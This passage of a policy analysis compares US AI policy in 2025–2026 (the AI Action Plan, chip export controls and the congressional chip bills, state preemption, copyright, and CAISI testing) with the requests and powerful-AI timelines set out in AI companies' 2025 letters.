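Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, wrote in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI and had to win it. Neither their introduction nor the rest of the text, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, mentions AGI or predicts when AI will reach any given ability. The closest the plan comes to a forecast is a warning that the most powerful systems might pose new national security risks "in the near future", for example in cyberattacks and biological weapons.

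Parts of the plan are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast. The advisers thought slow adoption by large organisations held AI back more than a lack of good models did. They also wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives by complementing their work, "not replacing it", soon after Amodei predicted heavy losses of entry-level office jobs. An official who expected a "country of geniuses" by 2027 might also have wanted faster adoption, but would probably have written more about what the next models could do.

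**Energy.** The White House accepted the case for faster permits but set no target in gigawatts. Agencies were to exempt routine data-centre work from full environmental review, put more projects through a federal fast-track process, and find federal land for data centres and their power plants. The plan also called for keeping existing power stations open and connecting reliable new ones sooner. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told the Commerce Department to support large data-centre projects financially, with measures such as loans, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. These covered most of what OpenAI had requested.

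**Purchasing.** The White House came close to granting Anthropic's request to use AI throughout federal office work. It wanted agencies, as far as practicable, to give every employee whose work could benefit a frontier language model and training. It added the condition that suppliers keep their models free of "top-down ideological bias". In August OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their assistants for a nominal $1. Anthropic later lost much of the goodwill it had gained from the offer when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

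**Security and statistics.** The plan called for new technical standards for high-security data centres and for working more closely with AI developers to counter spies and hackers. Anthropic had requested both. Anthropic had also wanted the Census Bureau to add survey questions about AI, but the White House told the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on jobs with data "they already collect".

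On open models, Meta and IBM got more of what they asked for than Anthropic did. The White House wrote that open models had value for start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and that the choice to release one was "fundamentally up to the developer". It proposed no export controls on model weights. Anthropic had asked for such controls, and IBM had opposed them.

### Chips: restricted, released and upgraded

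On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and related commitments. Anthropic, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation had asked for limits on the H20 in their letters. But according to Nvidia's filing to investors, the government said it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That worry was older than the letters and did not depend on when powerful AI would arrive.

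A month later, the government rejected Anthropic's position on a larger issue, the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it. Anthropic had asked the government to tighten the rule, while Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and Google had objected to it.

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on American technology. That strategy makes sense in a long commercial contest, but much less sense if, as Amodei had argued, the side with more chips in 2027 gains a lasting advantage.

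Anthropic objected nine days later, in its response to the action plan. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but wrote that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. It argued that selling the H20 would therefore make up for a shortage China could not fix itself. Anthropic also rejected Lutnick's reasoning, arguing that American sales would not divert Beijing from its aim of self-reliance.

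Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls on AI chips, but by the end of 2025 the administration had loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200. American rules had barred the chip from China when Anthropic wrote its letter. In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China. On 8 December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The H200 combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so it beats the H20 at both training and running models.

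It is less clear how many of these chips reached China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. But Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

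The action plan had promised stricter enforcement. It proposed using location checks built into chips, monitoring smuggling more closely, and controlling chip-making machines' parts as well as the machines themselves. It did not specify an amount of funding for the enforcement bureau, which Anthropic and Google had both wanted to strengthen. By November 2026, according to Nash, federal investigators were looking into illegal rerouting of chips, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies.

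### Congress takes up the chip controls

Congress has been more willing than the White House to restrict chip exports. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got another measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's version of that year's bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It was one of three measures that supporters wanted in the bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

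Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg, describes the three measures as they stood in early December:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
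- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

The measures gained support in November because of a scandal. Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation. Huang returned by the end of the month, after Trump vouched for him. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw "a developing consensus" for limits, and that White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

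On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal calls Scott the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain.

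If the bill becomes law in December, the 18 months will run until about June 2028. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely by about then. A short ban on the best chips is most useful if he is right, while the MATCH Act's limits on machines, which take effect more slowly, would matter more if powerful AI takes longer. The package as Faisal describes it would still leave the H200 open to case-by-case approval, so Chinese companies might be able to buy a better chip than the one Anthropic wanted to block in March 2025.

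### State laws and copyright

OpenAI, Google and IBM had asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, and the White House was sympathetic. But on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from Trump's tax bill.

The White House's action plan, released three weeks later, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funds. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission whether any state laws interfered with the agency's work, and promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". The plan contained nothing like OpenAI's proposal to exempt companies from state AI rules if they volunteered for federal testing.

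Trump went further on 11 December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to replace them. But an executive order cannot itself override a state law, and states kept legislating. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass the Illinois disclosure law in early 2026.

In its response to the plan, Anthropic agreed that a patchwork of state rules would be a burden and preferred a single national standard, but it opposed barring states from acting if the federal government did nothing.

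The plan does not mention copyright or fair use. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) listed model training among the questions that would "outlast the fanfare". But in his speech launching the plan, Trump took the companies' side, saying that nobody could run a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every book and article a model learned from.

The first important decisions came from the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to train on books but not to keep pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

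### From partnership to a "morally binding" accord

Most of the letters that discussed the AI Safety Institute wanted the government to keep it in some form. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, wanted the institute to report regularly to the White House on how new models were changing the risks. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

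The action plan gave CAISI the job of testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, checking Chinese models for hidden flaws, and recruiting leading researchers. The White House also wanted a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding how models work inside and keeping them under control. This went further on control than Anthropic had asked in its letter.

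But CAISI would test American models "in partnership with" their developers, and the plan did not require companies to take part or to publish their safety tests. Anthropic wrote that it "would have liked to see the report do more" on disclosure.

The government took a somewhat larger role in 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview. Amodei welcomed a Trump executive order that moved "incrementally" in that direction, but he wanted much more.

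On 29 September, Trump announced that he and a group of AI company leaders had signed an accord under which the industry would police itself, with internal and external reviews of its technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the trade publication Deadline as calling the accord "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

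By June 2026 Amodei thought there was enough evidence of danger to make tests compulsory. The administration responded with an accord that is binding only morally, so it gives officials no way to stop a company that breaks it. The accord is much closer to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had asked for in 2025 than to anything Amodei proposed.

### What officials made of the forecasts

Officials had heard that powerful AI might be near. In May 2025 Vice President Vance told the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

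Sacks was more dismissive. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In his description of those narratives, one company's model would improve itself so quickly that it left every other model behind. He wrote that the leading models were instead clustering around similar scores.

Sacks's observation was fair, but it was about how far ahead the leader would be, not when powerful AI would arrive. Several companies could still build it in 2027, a few months apart. His view helps explain the chip policy, because a government has more reason to care about market share if no company or country is about to pull far ahead. It has become less convincing in one respect, since AI now does a growing share of the work of improving AI.

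In September 2026, on the day of the accord, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

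Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The new name was not a forecast, and it did not mean that officials had accepted Amodei's dates. It could even make the forecasts harder to discuss in Washington, because a federal agency would now use "superintelligence" for an office chatbot. When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence two months after the order, they meant systems far more capable than people.

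### How much the letters mattered

On the day the plan was released, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's letter. The next day the White House reprinted that sentence in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise, and left out Anthropic's objection to H20 sales. Anthropic's response also gave a softer forecast than its March letter, saying powerful AI would come "in the coming years" without giving a date.

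OpenAI's Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the plan would "fuel growth, opportunity, and innovation for everyone, everywhere", according to an article excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM*. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the institute, said in the same article that the plan read like a wish list for the big AI companies.

Anthropic recognised its own ideas in the plan, and the National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors also found several of its recommendations there. The government received more than 10,000 responses, so almost any proposal in the plan was likely to match one of them. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that the plan incorporates many of the respondents' recommendations. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025), points out that the plan also mirrors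 many of Trump's existing aims.

A better test is what happened when a company asked for something the administration did not already want.

| Request | Supporters among the companies | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the H20 | Anthropic | Imposed in April 2025, reversed in July; H200 allowed from December |
| A tighter Diffusion Rule | Anthropic | Rule withdrawn |
| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Anthropic | Faster permits, no target |
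| Public finance for data centres | OpenAI | Ordered in July 2025 |
| More federal use of AI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Adopted |
| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | Adopted |
| Voluntary federal testing | OpenAI, Google, IBM | Adopted |
| Required testing if the evidence justified it | Anthropic | Not adopted |
| Preemption | OpenAI, Google, IBM | Moratorium defeated; court challenges ordered |
| Fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta, IBM | Left to the courts |

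Trump had promised cheaper energy and lighter regulation in his campaign, so he would probably have sought faster permits even without the companies' letters. The requests that went against his preferences, for a stricter Diffusion Rule and compulsory tests, failed. The one apparent exception is the H20 restriction, which lasted about three months.

We think the letters had their best chance of influencing details that nobody in the White House felt strongly about. CAISI's work on biological weapons and the research on how models work are plausible examples, though nonprofits pressed for these at least as hard as the companies. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a White House adviser, as the main staff drafter. His notes and early drafts would be much better evidence of influence than a comparison of the finished texts.

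The requests that depended most on powerful AI arriving soon had little success. The government did not adopt Anthropic's deadline for 50 gigawatts, and for most of the period it loosened the limits on finished chips. Requests for government testing did better, but testing was inexpensive and useful regardless of when powerful AI would arrive. The chip limits now before Congress owe their recent support to smuggling and a spy scandal, which can persuade senators who have no opinion on AI timelines.
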